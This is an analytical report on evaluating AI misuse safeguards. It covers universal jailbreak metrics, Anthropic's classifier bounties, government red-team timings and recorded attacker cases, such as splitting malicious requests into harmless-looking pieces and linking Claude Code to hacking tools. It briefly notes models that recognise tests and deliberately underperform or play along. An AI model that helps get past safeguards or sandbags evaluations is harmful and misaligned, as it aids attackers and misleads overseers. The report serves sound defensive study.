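In a hypothetical test, 50 people each spend 40 hours attacking a filter and make 200 attempts. With filter A, one tester finds a universal jailbreak after six hours and tries it twice on each of ten requests. Nobody else gets a harmful answer. With filter B, 20 testers each get an occasional harmful answer, but nobody finds an attack that works across the requests.

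| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got a harmful answer | 20 of 10,000 (0.2%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) |
| Testers who got at least one harmful answer | 1 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Time to the first universal jailbreak | 6 hours | None in 2,000 hours |

A developer could truthfully report that filter A stopped 99.8 percent of attacks and 49 of 50 attackers. But one person found a way past the filter in a working day, and anyone that person tells can use it. Filter B fails more often, yet an attacker who needs ten answers in a row would have a much harder time with it. Filter B is probably better against a long project such as making a weapon, though it might be worse against a harm that needs only one answer.

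If all 50 testers started together, they had spent about 300 hours between them when the jailbreak appeared, and the developer could report that instead of six hours.

The share of attempts that succeed is also easy to change without changing the safeguards. If a tester automates thousands of clumsy attempts, for example, the share falls. The share is more useful for comparing models that receive the same prompts. In September 2026, Scale AI sent 1,849 single-message cyber requests to six models. The worst, a model with freely downloadable weights, gave harmful help on 44 percent of them. Every closed model stayed under 16 percent, and the two best stayed under 1 percent. Because the test used only single messages, the results are weak evidence of how the models would respond to an attacker who keeps the conversation going.

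FAR.AI, a nonprofit, measures how well safeguards hold in money instead of hours. In July 2026 it combined known attack techniques automatically and calculated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the domains tested and $24 for cyber misuse alone. The cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It cautions that the figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

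People also define "universal" differently. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In Anthropic's tests, a universal jailbreak had to get detailed answers to every question on the list. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that developers report in a standard form how easily people can bypass them and how well the model performs when someone does. It also recommends separate results for each way of accessing a model, since safeguards may differ between platforms.

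### Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented safeguard tests are Anthropic's tests of its constitutional classifiers. The first, whose results Anthropic published in early 2025, was a bug bounty programme run through the firm HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, from experienced red-teamers to motivated newcomers, and estimates that 183 actively took part. They had two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the classifiers to them and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions were answered.

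An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an average answer from the helpful-only model. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gives, no report met the standard on more than five questions, and no tester met it on more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

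The filters achieved this robustness by refusing too much, including about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. Safeguard tests should also measure such refusals, because a filter that refused everything would pass any test of robustness alone. One report had also appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in how Anthropic had set up the system, which kept sending text for a short time after the filter had flagged it. An attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system, so testing the complete system is safer than testing the filter alone.

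In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

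Four of 339 participants is about 1 percent, but the 339 seems to leave out people who tried and got nowhere, since Anthropic's chart shows the same number passing the first question. However low the rate, one participant was enough to show that a universal jailbreak existed.

The demo was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not update the filters during the week. The grader made mistakes, and it refused to grade about 10 percent of submissions for one question. Most users tried again, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.26 percent of all submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grader.

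Anthropic kept testing and redesigning the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions, all tested on eight questions about weapons. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight | Time to find |
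|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| Judges each reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| Cheap first check, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Production version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 30 hours for the one |

The production version protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, a large improvement on the 2025 prototype. It also had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If it were as vulnerable as the last generation, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The production version is therefore probably less vulnerable, but this is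 less certain than the fourfold difference in rates suggests. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests, which makes their results harder to compare.

More importantly, the third row shows that the bounty result alone would have led readers to overestimate the filter. None of the bounty participants found an attack that answered all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for the same version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

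### How long government experts need

The UK AISI measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. For requests related to biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. That is about 40 times the effort, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

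Not every system has improved this much. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It credits the improvement to companies adding extra layers of protection and working hard to find and fix jailbreaks. The strength of a model's safeguards had little to do with its capability. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science benchmark explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

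*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, reports that breaking the safeguards on recent models took from about 30 minutes for some companies' models to about five hours for others. The time also depends on the request. Companies have concentrated on a few kinds of misuse, so the same model might take hours to break on biology and ten minutes on something else. A model can therefore look robust in its system card even though people post jailbreaks of it on social media the same week. With an open-weight model, an attacker can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any additional filters, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

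In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This may be the same finding as the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April. The six hours aren't directly comparable with the seven hours in the earlier report, because they concern a different kind of misuse. The institute had found safeguards against other kinds of misuse much easier to break than those for biology, so six hours for hacking could mean that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were catching up with the best biological ones.

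Better tools can also shorten these times, even if the model doesn't change. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Times measured before such a tool existed may overstate how long an expert now needs.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes test results for many models side by side. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models in its tests of chemical and biological safeguards and reports the chance that a single attempt will break them. These are its figures for three models released in November 2026:

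| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The tracker makes it easy to compare models, because Gray Swan runs the same kind of test on each one. On chemical misuse, an attempt against Gemini 4 Neon was about four times as likely to succeed as one against GPT-6.2 Astra. But the figures measure individual breaks rather than universal jailbreaks, and they don't show how long an attacker would need to get all the answers for a whole project.

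Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions, which have paid participants more than $1 million since September 2024. The competitions cover other harms besides weapons. In one set of results for 26 models, only 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of 4,508 participants, or about 26 percent, broke at least one model.

Gray Swan also sells adversarial testing to the companies whose models it ranks. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers them findings they can cite when they publish a model. Gray Swan could therefore be reluctant to embarrass a customer, but it could also benefit from making safeguards look weak enough to need more testing. Neither incentive shows that the figures are wrong. Gray Swan publishes its methods and a policy on independence, and says it publishes every result. It keeps the test questions private, which is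 sensible, but outsiders therefore can't check whether the questions resemble what an attacker would ask.

### What thousands of tester-hours prove

Many announcements give large totals of testing hours, which are easy to misread. For the 2025 bounty programme, Anthropic's announcement gives more than 3,000 hours, while Sharma and colleagues' best estimate is 4,720, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this estimate on usage logs and checked it against the hours testers reported, which testers may exaggerate.

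The total combines short efforts by many people. On the best estimate, the 183 active participants spent an average of about 26 hours each. In the public demo, the average was about 11. The four attacks that later defeated the last-generation classifiers on all eight questions took 27 hours on average, and the one against the next version took 100. Many participants probably stopped before putting in as many hours as the successful attacks took. A hundred people who each work for 20 hours will try many different ideas, but their results don't show what one determined person could do in 2,000 hours.

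Estimates of how often testers will find a jailbreak depend heavily on treating all hours of testing as equal. The production classifiers went through an estimated 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of producing one, this would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate higher than about one per 580 hours. But newcomers are much less likely to find a jailbreak in an hour than the UK AISI's specialists, who needed only about seven hours to break a leading system in 2025. Testers also improve with practice. If Anthropic had ended its demo after five days, it would have reported thousands of attempts and no complete success.

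Payment also affects the hours. In the bounty programme, an answer earned the reward once it had half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer, so testers had little reason to look for a stronger attack. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers might have found one with better incentives.

A large total still provides some evidence. If hundreds of people with good information and a chance to win thousands of dollars don't find a universal jailbreak, an attacker with similar skill is unlikely to find one in an afternoon. That is useful to a developer worried mainly about novices, but it is much weaker evidence about a skilled team, or about a novice who can copy someone else's jailbreak. Similarly, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, and how much weight that deserves depends on who looked and for how long.

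The hours also apply only to the safeguards that were in place at the time. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its test changed from one day to the next and took this as evidence that companies were modifying their safeguards.

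## How red teams differ from real attackers

People who attack a model for a salary or a bounty differ from people who want to hurt someone, and they work under different conditions. Some of these differences make a test understate the danger, and others make it overstate it. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, call the gap between the test and the real threat "the delta" and ask researchers to consider it when they interpret results. A developer can't assume these errors cancel out, because they differ in size and some apply only to certain attackers.

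### Why a test may understate the danger

Testers usually have less time than attackers. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) describes two early exercises. About 50 outside experts each spent 10 to 40 hours testing OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, and about 2,200 people at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023 had 50 minutes each to attempt up to 21 tasks. Active participants in Anthropic's later bounty programme averaged about 26 hours. In computer security, a team that imitates a particular adversary may work for weeks or months. A short test can find weaknesses an attacker would find in the first few days, but probably not those that take longer to find.

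There are also far fewer testers than users. Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to become less effective after launch, partly because many more people can look for ways past them. Suppose one user in a million can find a universal jailbreak. A red team of 200 would almost certainly not include such a person, but a product with 100 million users would have about a hundred of them.

If even one of those hundred posts the jailbreak online, people with no skill can use it. Testers who work before launch can't benefit from such sharing, because the public hasn't attacked the model yet. They can search the internet for methods that worked on older models, but not for weaknesses that people will discover in the new one after launch.

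Some testers have less reason to persist than an attacker does. Clymer and colleagues warn that testers may get bored and stop looking for new attacks, or have a financial interest in the model's launch. Majumdar and colleagues report that exposure to harmful content and long periods of adversarial thinking can harm red-teamers psychologically and make them less productive. But a tester who could win $15,000 may try harder than an attacker with a passing interest in poisons.

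Testers have to obey the law, so they can't pay with a stolen credit card, take over a stranger's account or forge an identity document to open a new one. For ethical reasons, they also won't make a dangerous virus to test the model's advice, so they can't go back to the model with the results of a real experiment and ask what went wrong.

A red team may lack specialist knowledge that some attackers have. This is most likely for weapons, where the relevant expertise may be classified, as Ee and colleagues note. Most testing is also only in English, and most in-house red-teamers know little about linguistics or other cultures, according to Majumdar and colleagues. An attacker who works in Persian or Chinese may therefore find weaknesses that an English-speaking team never looked for.

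Attackers can use tools that did not exist when a model was tested, so the test can badly underestimate what they can do with the same model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the software flaws of one common type. Another project then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. The model then exploited 71 percent of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

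Finally, attackers can combine models. A developer usually asks a red team to test its own model, but an attacker who gets a refusal can take that part of the work to a competitor's model. Wang and colleagues point out that a safe model can become dangerous when someone combines it with tools, or even with other safe models.

### Why a test may overstate the danger

Developers often choose testers who are better at getting past safeguards than the novices they represent. If a professional needs three hours to find a jailbreak, a novice working alone might need weeks or never find one, so the test can overstate how easily novices get past the safeguards. This error disappears if the attacker is also a professional, and the test can understate the risk if the attacker is a state with its own specialists.

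Most testers also don't have to worry about losing their accounts or going to prison. They can send thousands of openly malicious requests and learn from each refusal. Wang and colleagues consider attacks that depend on unlimited requests unrealistic because a developer can ban the user or fix the weakness before the attack succeeds. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer also has a person review the most serious incidents and report the user to the authorities.

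In the same example, testers can pick the easiest harmful requests from the list and try them in any order. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers have less choice, because they need particular answers, roughly in sequence and in the right proportions. A tester who gets 15 out of 20 requests answered has a high score, but an attacker with the same 15 answers would still fail if the missing five include a step that the rest depend on.

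Testers who know the right answer have another advantage, because they can spot the model's mistakes and press it to correct them. If the developer uses harmless substitute questions, testers may be able to look up the answers online. An attacker who doesn't know the answer and gets three conflicting sets of instructions has to guess which one to follow.

Most misuse tests produce only text, so testers don't have to buy materials without attracting attention, keep cells alive or build a device that works. This matters a lot for biological weapons, since very few novices in Hong and colleagues' trial completed the core tasks even in a fully equipped laboratory. It matters much less for cyberattacks, which an attacker may be able to carry out entirely from a computer.

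### Differences in the test itself

Some errors would remain even if the developer could hire real criminals as testers, because they come from the task or the model.

When testers use a proxy task because the real one is too dangerous, Wang and colleagues advise assuming a larger gap between the test and reality. The proxy can understate or overstate the risk. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a proxy task may be too narrow, so that people with more freedom could achieve more with the model than the test suggests. A proxy task can also be easier than the real one, for example if it leaves out the part of a procedure that usually goes wrong. In a safeguard test, a filter trained to recognise questions about weapons may let a harmless substitute through, which makes the filter look weaker than it is.

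The format of the conversation can also hide weaknesses. Many jailbreak researchers look for a single message that gets a forbidden answer. According to Wang and colleagues, models trained to resist such messages remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a longer conversation. A test that allows only one message per attempt will therefore usually understate the danger.

Testers often work with an earlier version of the model than the developer releases, as in Anthropic's human trials for Claude Mythos 5. A capability test on an earlier version usually understates the danger, because further training may add abilities. The error in a safeguard test is harder to predict, because the developer's later changes may fix the weaknesses that testers found but may also introduce new ones.

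The model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models are becoming better at recognising tests and exploit loopholes in them more often. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a model might recognise a hacking test and deliberately do badly, which would make the test understate the danger. Suspicion can also make a test overstate the danger. Wang and colleagues think that a model faced with a wildly unrealistic situation, such as a threat to its family, may conclude that it is in an exercise and "play along", giving help it would refuse in a real conversation.

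In their May 2025 safety case, Clymer and colleagues argued that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. They also thought a model was unlikely to have goals of its own that would lead it to help novices cause large-scale harm. The second claim may still hold, but the first depends on what models could do at the time, so a developer would need to check it again for each new model.

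| Difference | Usual effect on the result | What can change the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have less time | Understates danger | The harm requires only a few answers |
| There are fewer testers than users | Understates danger | The developer gives access only to a small, vetted group |
| Attackers share what they find | Understates danger | The developer finds and fixes shared jailbreaks quickly |
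| Testers have a weaker motive | Understates danger | Testers can win large sums, or the attacker is only mildly interested |
| Testers obey legal and ethical limits | Understates danger | The attacker has no criminal contacts or resources |
| Testers lack specialist skill | Understates danger | The attacker is a novice |
| Better tools appear later | Understates danger | The developer repeats the test with the new tools |
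| Attackers combine several models | Understates danger | Other models add nothing the attacker needs |
| Testers are better at jailbreaking | Overstates danger | The attacker is an expert or can copy an expert's jailbreak |
| Testers don't risk bans or arrest | Overstates danger | The attacker can easily replace lost accounts |
| Testers choose the easiest requests | Overstates danger | The easy answers are enough to cause harm |
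| Testers know the right answer | Overstates danger | The attacker knows the subject well |
| Testers skip the physical steps | Overstates danger | The attack takes place entirely on computers |
| Testers use a proxy task | Either | It understates danger if it is too narrow, and overstates it if it leaves out difficult steps |
| Testers send only single messages | Understates danger | The attacker also gives up after one message |
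| Testers use an earlier model version | Either | It usually understates capabilities, but safeguards may have become stronger or weaker |
| The model suspects a test | Either | It may hide its abilities or play along |

### Recorded misuse

AI companies' threat reports about malicious users they have caught are useful for checking which of the differences matter in practice, but they leave out attackers whom nobody detected. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Companies also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covering December 2025 to August 2026, presents notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The attackers in such reports may be more ambitious than the average malicious user but less careful than the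 best.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study for Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts for which they had enough detail. Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. About 69 percent used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, but only 6.5 percent used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

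Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score that combined the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of users with at least medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The scores measure how much attention defenders should give a user, not how likely an attack is to succeed. Still, the weak correlation is a reason not to assume that less skilled attackers always get less dangerous help.

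#### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The user with the highest possible score ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and suspected was state-sponsored. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to openly available security software and had it carry out many stages of the attack by itself.

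Guru and colleagues found that this campaign used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue, but dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built software to link these techniques together. A red team that tested each technique separately could have found that the model gave modest help with each one and missed what it could do when someone combined them.

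By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every type of cyberattacker it had investigated was using the same approach, and that anyone could download ready-made software for much of it. This supports the concern about tools that appear after a test, because a group of specialists had to develop the method, but individuals could copy it within a year.

#### Who the attackers were and how long they kept going

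Some attackers had state backing, and others were criminals or people with political motives. Anthropic describes one espionage group that targeted about 50 organisations and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates. A politically motivated hacker working alone took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. These people don't fit neatly into the novice and expert categories developers use to choose testers.

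Many of the real attackers kept going for weeks or months, and few testers spend that long on one model. The political hacker's campaign lasted a month and used only stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model. A researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

Bans often delayed people without stopping them. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries hidden access to its models. The operator returned within days and was using new accounts under new identities within weeks. Criminals also buy and sell stolen keys. OpenAI (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who ran several accounts while developing malware. Testers' freedom from bans therefore matters less than it seems, at least when they represent attackers who can buy stolen keys. It probably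 still matters when they represent someone with one account and no criminal contacts.

The same platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise reports that attackers may use different models at different stages. Testing one model can't show how much an attacker would gain from using several.

#### Ordinary uses and simple attacks

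Much of the recorded activity of real attackers is mundane. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who added AI to what they were already doing, including an organised scam network that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the people behind an influence operation asked ChatGPT to format data for spreadsheets and polish their work reports. No sensible filter would block such requests, but they still save attackers time.

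Real attacks on AI systems are also often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, as Majumdar and colleagues note. Many attackers don't need a clever jailbreak. One Iranian user in Anthropic's September report got nine refusals to ten openly malicious requests, but had more success after breaking the work into harmless-looking pieces. A red team that concentrates on new attacks could miss this kind of ordinary misuse. It could also make safeguards look weaker than they are by using an attack that no real user is likely to try.

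However, more advanced cases are becoming more common. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The May 2026 edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reported that attackers were moving from early experiments to using AI on an industrial scale. Google has also identified an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and believes AI helped to develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first.

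#### Biology and conventional weapons

The biological cases in Anthropic's September report involve working scientists, some in state-supported programmes. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and much of the research could help develop vaccines or medicines. But the scientists already had training, colleagues and in some cases access to laboratories, which the novices in most safeguard tests lack. Anthropic had designed its biological filter mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, and in the two cases about toxins the filter let most of the work through.

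The filter blocked the bird flu researcher's work with Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest, which Anthropic estimates helped mainly with clerical tasks. A safeguard can therefore reduce the danger without stopping the user, and a simple count of successful and failed attempts would not show that reduction.

The clearest example of the difference physical work makes is a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for weapons. Safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. A red team that stopped once the software was ready might have counted the attack as a success.

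Within hours of the launch, the group returned to Claude to ask why the rocket had failed. Testers who never build anything can't measure how useful the model is after a failed attempt. Leaving out the physical steps overstates the danger by removing a major obstacle, but it also removes an opportunity for the model to help. That help could be important to an attacker who is able to fail and try again.

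All the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one attempt to copy a stronger model's abilities rather than use it in an attack. The cases are good evidence of how attackers behave, but not of what the same people could achieve with the most capable models.

### The argument that evaluators must outdo attackers

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a misuse test that finds a danger is informative even if the evaluators are less skilled than a real attacker. But if the evaluators find nothing, they can't conclude that attackers will also find nothing unless they are better than the attackers at discovering what the model can do and have thought of every route to harm that an attacker might take. In December 2024, Barnett and Thiergart believed that evaluators could meet these conditions in principle,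 but that the evaluations of the time were extremely likely to miss important dangers.

Barnett and Thiergart also explain that evaluators could gain an advantage over attackers if a developer gives them a helpful-only model or lets them train the model further to bring out dangerous abilities. Attackers can't do this without the model's weights, so the advantage largely disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs, but not necessarily states, whose abilities are classified and therefore hard to estimate.

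They suggest that state attackers might not be a pressing concern while models remain below human ability, because these attackers could find it easier to do the work themselves. They add that this would change if a model made attacks much cheaper or let people automate them on a large scale. That has now happened for cyberattacks. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign thought it worthwhile to build software around Claude, so a developer can no longer assume that skilled attackers won't bother using a model.

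The best reply is that Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires less of the red team. The developer only has to keep expected harm below its threshold, so the red team needs to be better than individual novices on average, not every possible attacker. The red team also keeps working after launch, when it can look for the same shared jailbreaks that novices would find. It doesn't have to predict every attack found later, as long as it notices new ones early enough for the developer to respond.

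This deals well with the problems of time and shared jailbreaks if the attacker is a novice who needs months to cause harm. It doesn't address the objection that evaluators may overlook a whole route to harm, because the developer still relies on experts to decide which route matters. Recorded misuse also makes the comparison with novices less reassuring than it was in 2025. An amateur who downloads an expert's attack software is no longer limited by their own skill, so testers would need at least the same software to stay ahead.

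Barnett and Thiergart's condition still applies when the attackers have a state's resources or the attack takes only a few days, and a red team that finds nothing then gives little reassurance. The same is true of open-weight models, even when the attacker is a novice, because the developer can't respond to new attacks on copies that people already have.

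## Narrowing the gap in how the test is run

A developer can reduce some of the differences between testers and attackers by changing who the testers are, what they know, what they may use and how they are paid. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists many such measures in Practice 4.2 of NIST AI 800-1, its voluntary draft guidance on misuse. The two published drafts differ on whether the testers should come from outside the company.

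### The two drafts of NIST AI 800-1

The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (July 2024) advised developers to rely on external experts who are meaningfully independent of the company and have no incentives that conflict with their goal. The second draft (January 2025) recommends choosing testers for their ability to succeed, and independence is only one of the factors to consider. A developer that relies on a skilled internal team could follow the second draft but not the first.

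Practice 4.2 contains nine recommendations in each draft. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Verify that a well-resourced team fails before concluding that an attacker is unlikely to succeed | Find out whether a well-resourced team can succeed |
| Proxy tasks | Safe, and similar enough to the real task to allow reliable inferences | At least as easy as causing the real harm |
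| Testers | Independent external experts without conflicting incentives | People able to succeed, considering expertise, independence, diversity and incentives |
| Goal | Set in advance, with incentives and accountability | The same, plus a measure of success |
| Gaps in skill, resources and time | Compare the team with the attacker, account for gaps when interpreting the result, and consider compensating for them | Compare the team with the attacker, resource it as well as possible, and consider compensating for remaining gaps |
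| Legal protection | Consider waiving terms of service and covering testers' legal liability | Minimise legal and institutional obstacles, for example by waiving terms of service and liability |
| Information | At least as much as an attacker would have | The same |
| Access | Find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds | The same, and consider testing with and without safeguards and inside a finished product |
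| Later discoveries | State the period the result covers, and allow for methods that become public during it | Consider methods that may become public, and how fast the developer could learn of them and respond |

The second draft is clearer about proxy tasks, but Practice 4.2 drops two useful pieces of advice. It no longer recommends stating how long a result should hold, or accounting for remaining gaps when interpreting a red team's result, although NIST kept similar advice on gaps for capability tests in Practice 4.1. Some gap will nearly always remain, since NIST warns that organisations may be unable to simulate an attacker's time, resources or niche expertise.

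NIST does not appear to have published a final version by December 2026. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* has listed the guidance as "processing consultation" since then. In a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner (2024) still described the guidance as a draft.

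### More access and easier tasks

If testers have less time than an attacker, the developer can compensate by giving them more access, such as letting them switch off one filter at a time. Clymer and colleagues say testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice will. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, the testers need that description beforehand.

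Sharing more with the red team creates a security risk and makes a success harder to interpret. NIST's answer is to find the lowest level of access at which the team still succeeds. For example, a team that broke a filter with the help of its design documents could try again with only the access an ordinary customer has. This check is imperfect because people can't forget the documents they have read. Extra access also can't supply knowledge the team lacks, such as how a state laboratory would approach the problem.

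The developer can instead make the task easier, for example by dividing it into pieces. If testers fail at a task easier than the real one, an attacker of similar skill would probably fail at the real one too. NIST's rule that a proxy task should be at least as easy as causing the real harm follows the same reasoning. However, easier tasks produce more false alarms, because succeeding at one is weaker evidence that an attacker could cause harm.

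Dividing the task can also hide a danger, because testers who try each piece separately learn little about how well the model helps someone combine the pieces, as the attackers did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

Legal protection is easier for the developer to provide. If the developer waives its terms of service and promises not to sue, testers can make openly malicious requests without worrying about losing their accounts. But a developer can waive only its own claims, so its testers still can't use stolen payment cards.

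### Mixed teams

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer hires contractors for their skill and record at getting past safeguards, so that they represent the upper end of what a novice could do. It also runs a public competition, which brings in people with a wider range of approaches. This variety partly makes up for the red team being much smaller than the public.

One group of testers may not be enough, since expert red-teamers found universal jailbreaks for a version of Anthropic's classifiers after bounty participants had failed to find any. Conversely, professionals who learned the same methods may overlook something that an amateur tries by accident.

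The developer in the example doesn't choose either group for its knowledge of biology or hacking. That makes sense if the attacker is a novice, but a test meant to represent expert attackers also needs specialists, and NIST includes relevant expertise among its factors. A mixed team costs more to vet and manage, and it exposes more people to the hazardous questions. Even several hundred testers can miss a jailbreak that very few people would find.

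### Pay, shares and boredom

Clymer and colleagues' contractors receive a flat wage and a bonus for maximising the risk the test measures. Competition participants earn money only when they get requests answered. Both groups therefore have a reason to keep trying, which partly substitutes for a real attacker's motivation.

The main danger of paying for success is that testers will do whatever earns the money. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme, for example, the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. Clymer and colleagues recommend matching testers' rewards to the threat, so testers should also lose something for behaviour that would get a real user banned. A bonus still can't reproduce the motivation of someone who wants to cause harm for its own sake, regardless of what they lose.

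This kind of pay suits people who attack a model, but not people who judge whether it is safe. OpenAI never ties outside assessors' pay to their results, because it wants their evidence to confirm or add to its safety claims. An assessor who earned more for finding danger would have a reason to exaggerate. A red team member has less opportunity to do so, since the developer can check a jailbreak by repeating it. An organisation that does both jobs would need a separate payment arrangement for each.

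Clymer and colleagues also recommend that testers hold no equity in the developer and not otherwise benefit substantially from the launch. The rule is easy to apply to contractors, but it would exclude many of the company's own staff, who may know the model best. It also leaves some conflicts of interest in place, since a contractor without shares may still want to be hired for the next test and could worry that an embarrassing result would reduce their chances.

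Testers can also get bored and stop looking for new attacks. The developer in the example removes contractors who perform much worse than the others, which puts pressure on the rest, but it then has to find and train replacements to keep the team the same size. The rule could also remove someone who has spent a month on an unusual attack that is about to work. Because the rule compares testers only with each other, it won't detect when the whole team has lost interest.

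### Using what attackers could find or buy

Novices can search social media for jailbreaks, pay other people to help, or ask a second AI model. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers use anything a novice could, including research papers, other models, crowd-work platforms, black markets, and a cash budget.

Real attackers can combine several models and copy jailbreaks that other people have found, and the test should account for this. If someone posts a jailbreak online, the red team should be able to find it as quickly as an attacker would.

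Buying on black markets is the hardest part in practice. The developer would be paying people who may be criminals, and its lawyers might reasonably object. Before launch, there may also be nothing for sale that works on the new model. Even testers allowed to use everything available will miss what becomes available later, so this remedy works best if testing continues after release.

### OpenAI's attempt to stand in for a capable attacker

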